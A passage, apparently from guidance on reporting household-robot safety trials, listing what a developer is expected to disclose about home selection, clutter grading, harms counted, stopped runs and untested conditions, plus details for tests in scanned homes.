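| Choice of homes | 40 homes, recruited through two housing associations; 25 other households declined |
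| Preparation | The team asked residents not to tidy, but removed loose rugs in six homes |
| Clutter | Separate floor and surface grades for each home, with the width of its narrowest route |
| Results at each level | The number of homes, runs and harms at each grade, with margins of error |
| Assumed shares | 30% of use in clutter, with results for 10% and 50% as well |
| Harms counted | Injuries, spills, broken objects and any object moved more than 1 cm; no check for displaced cables |
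| Excluded or interrupted runs | Seven runs that an operator stopped, with the reason for each |
| Untested conditions | Blocked exits and paths under 60 cm, in an estimated 10% of customers' homes |

For tests in scanned homes, the developer should also report whether anyone tidied before the scan, which objects the team inserted afterwards, and the robot size and step limit used for the navigation mesh. Without the step limit, readers can't tell whether the robot avoided shoes in a hallway or drove over them without registering a collision.
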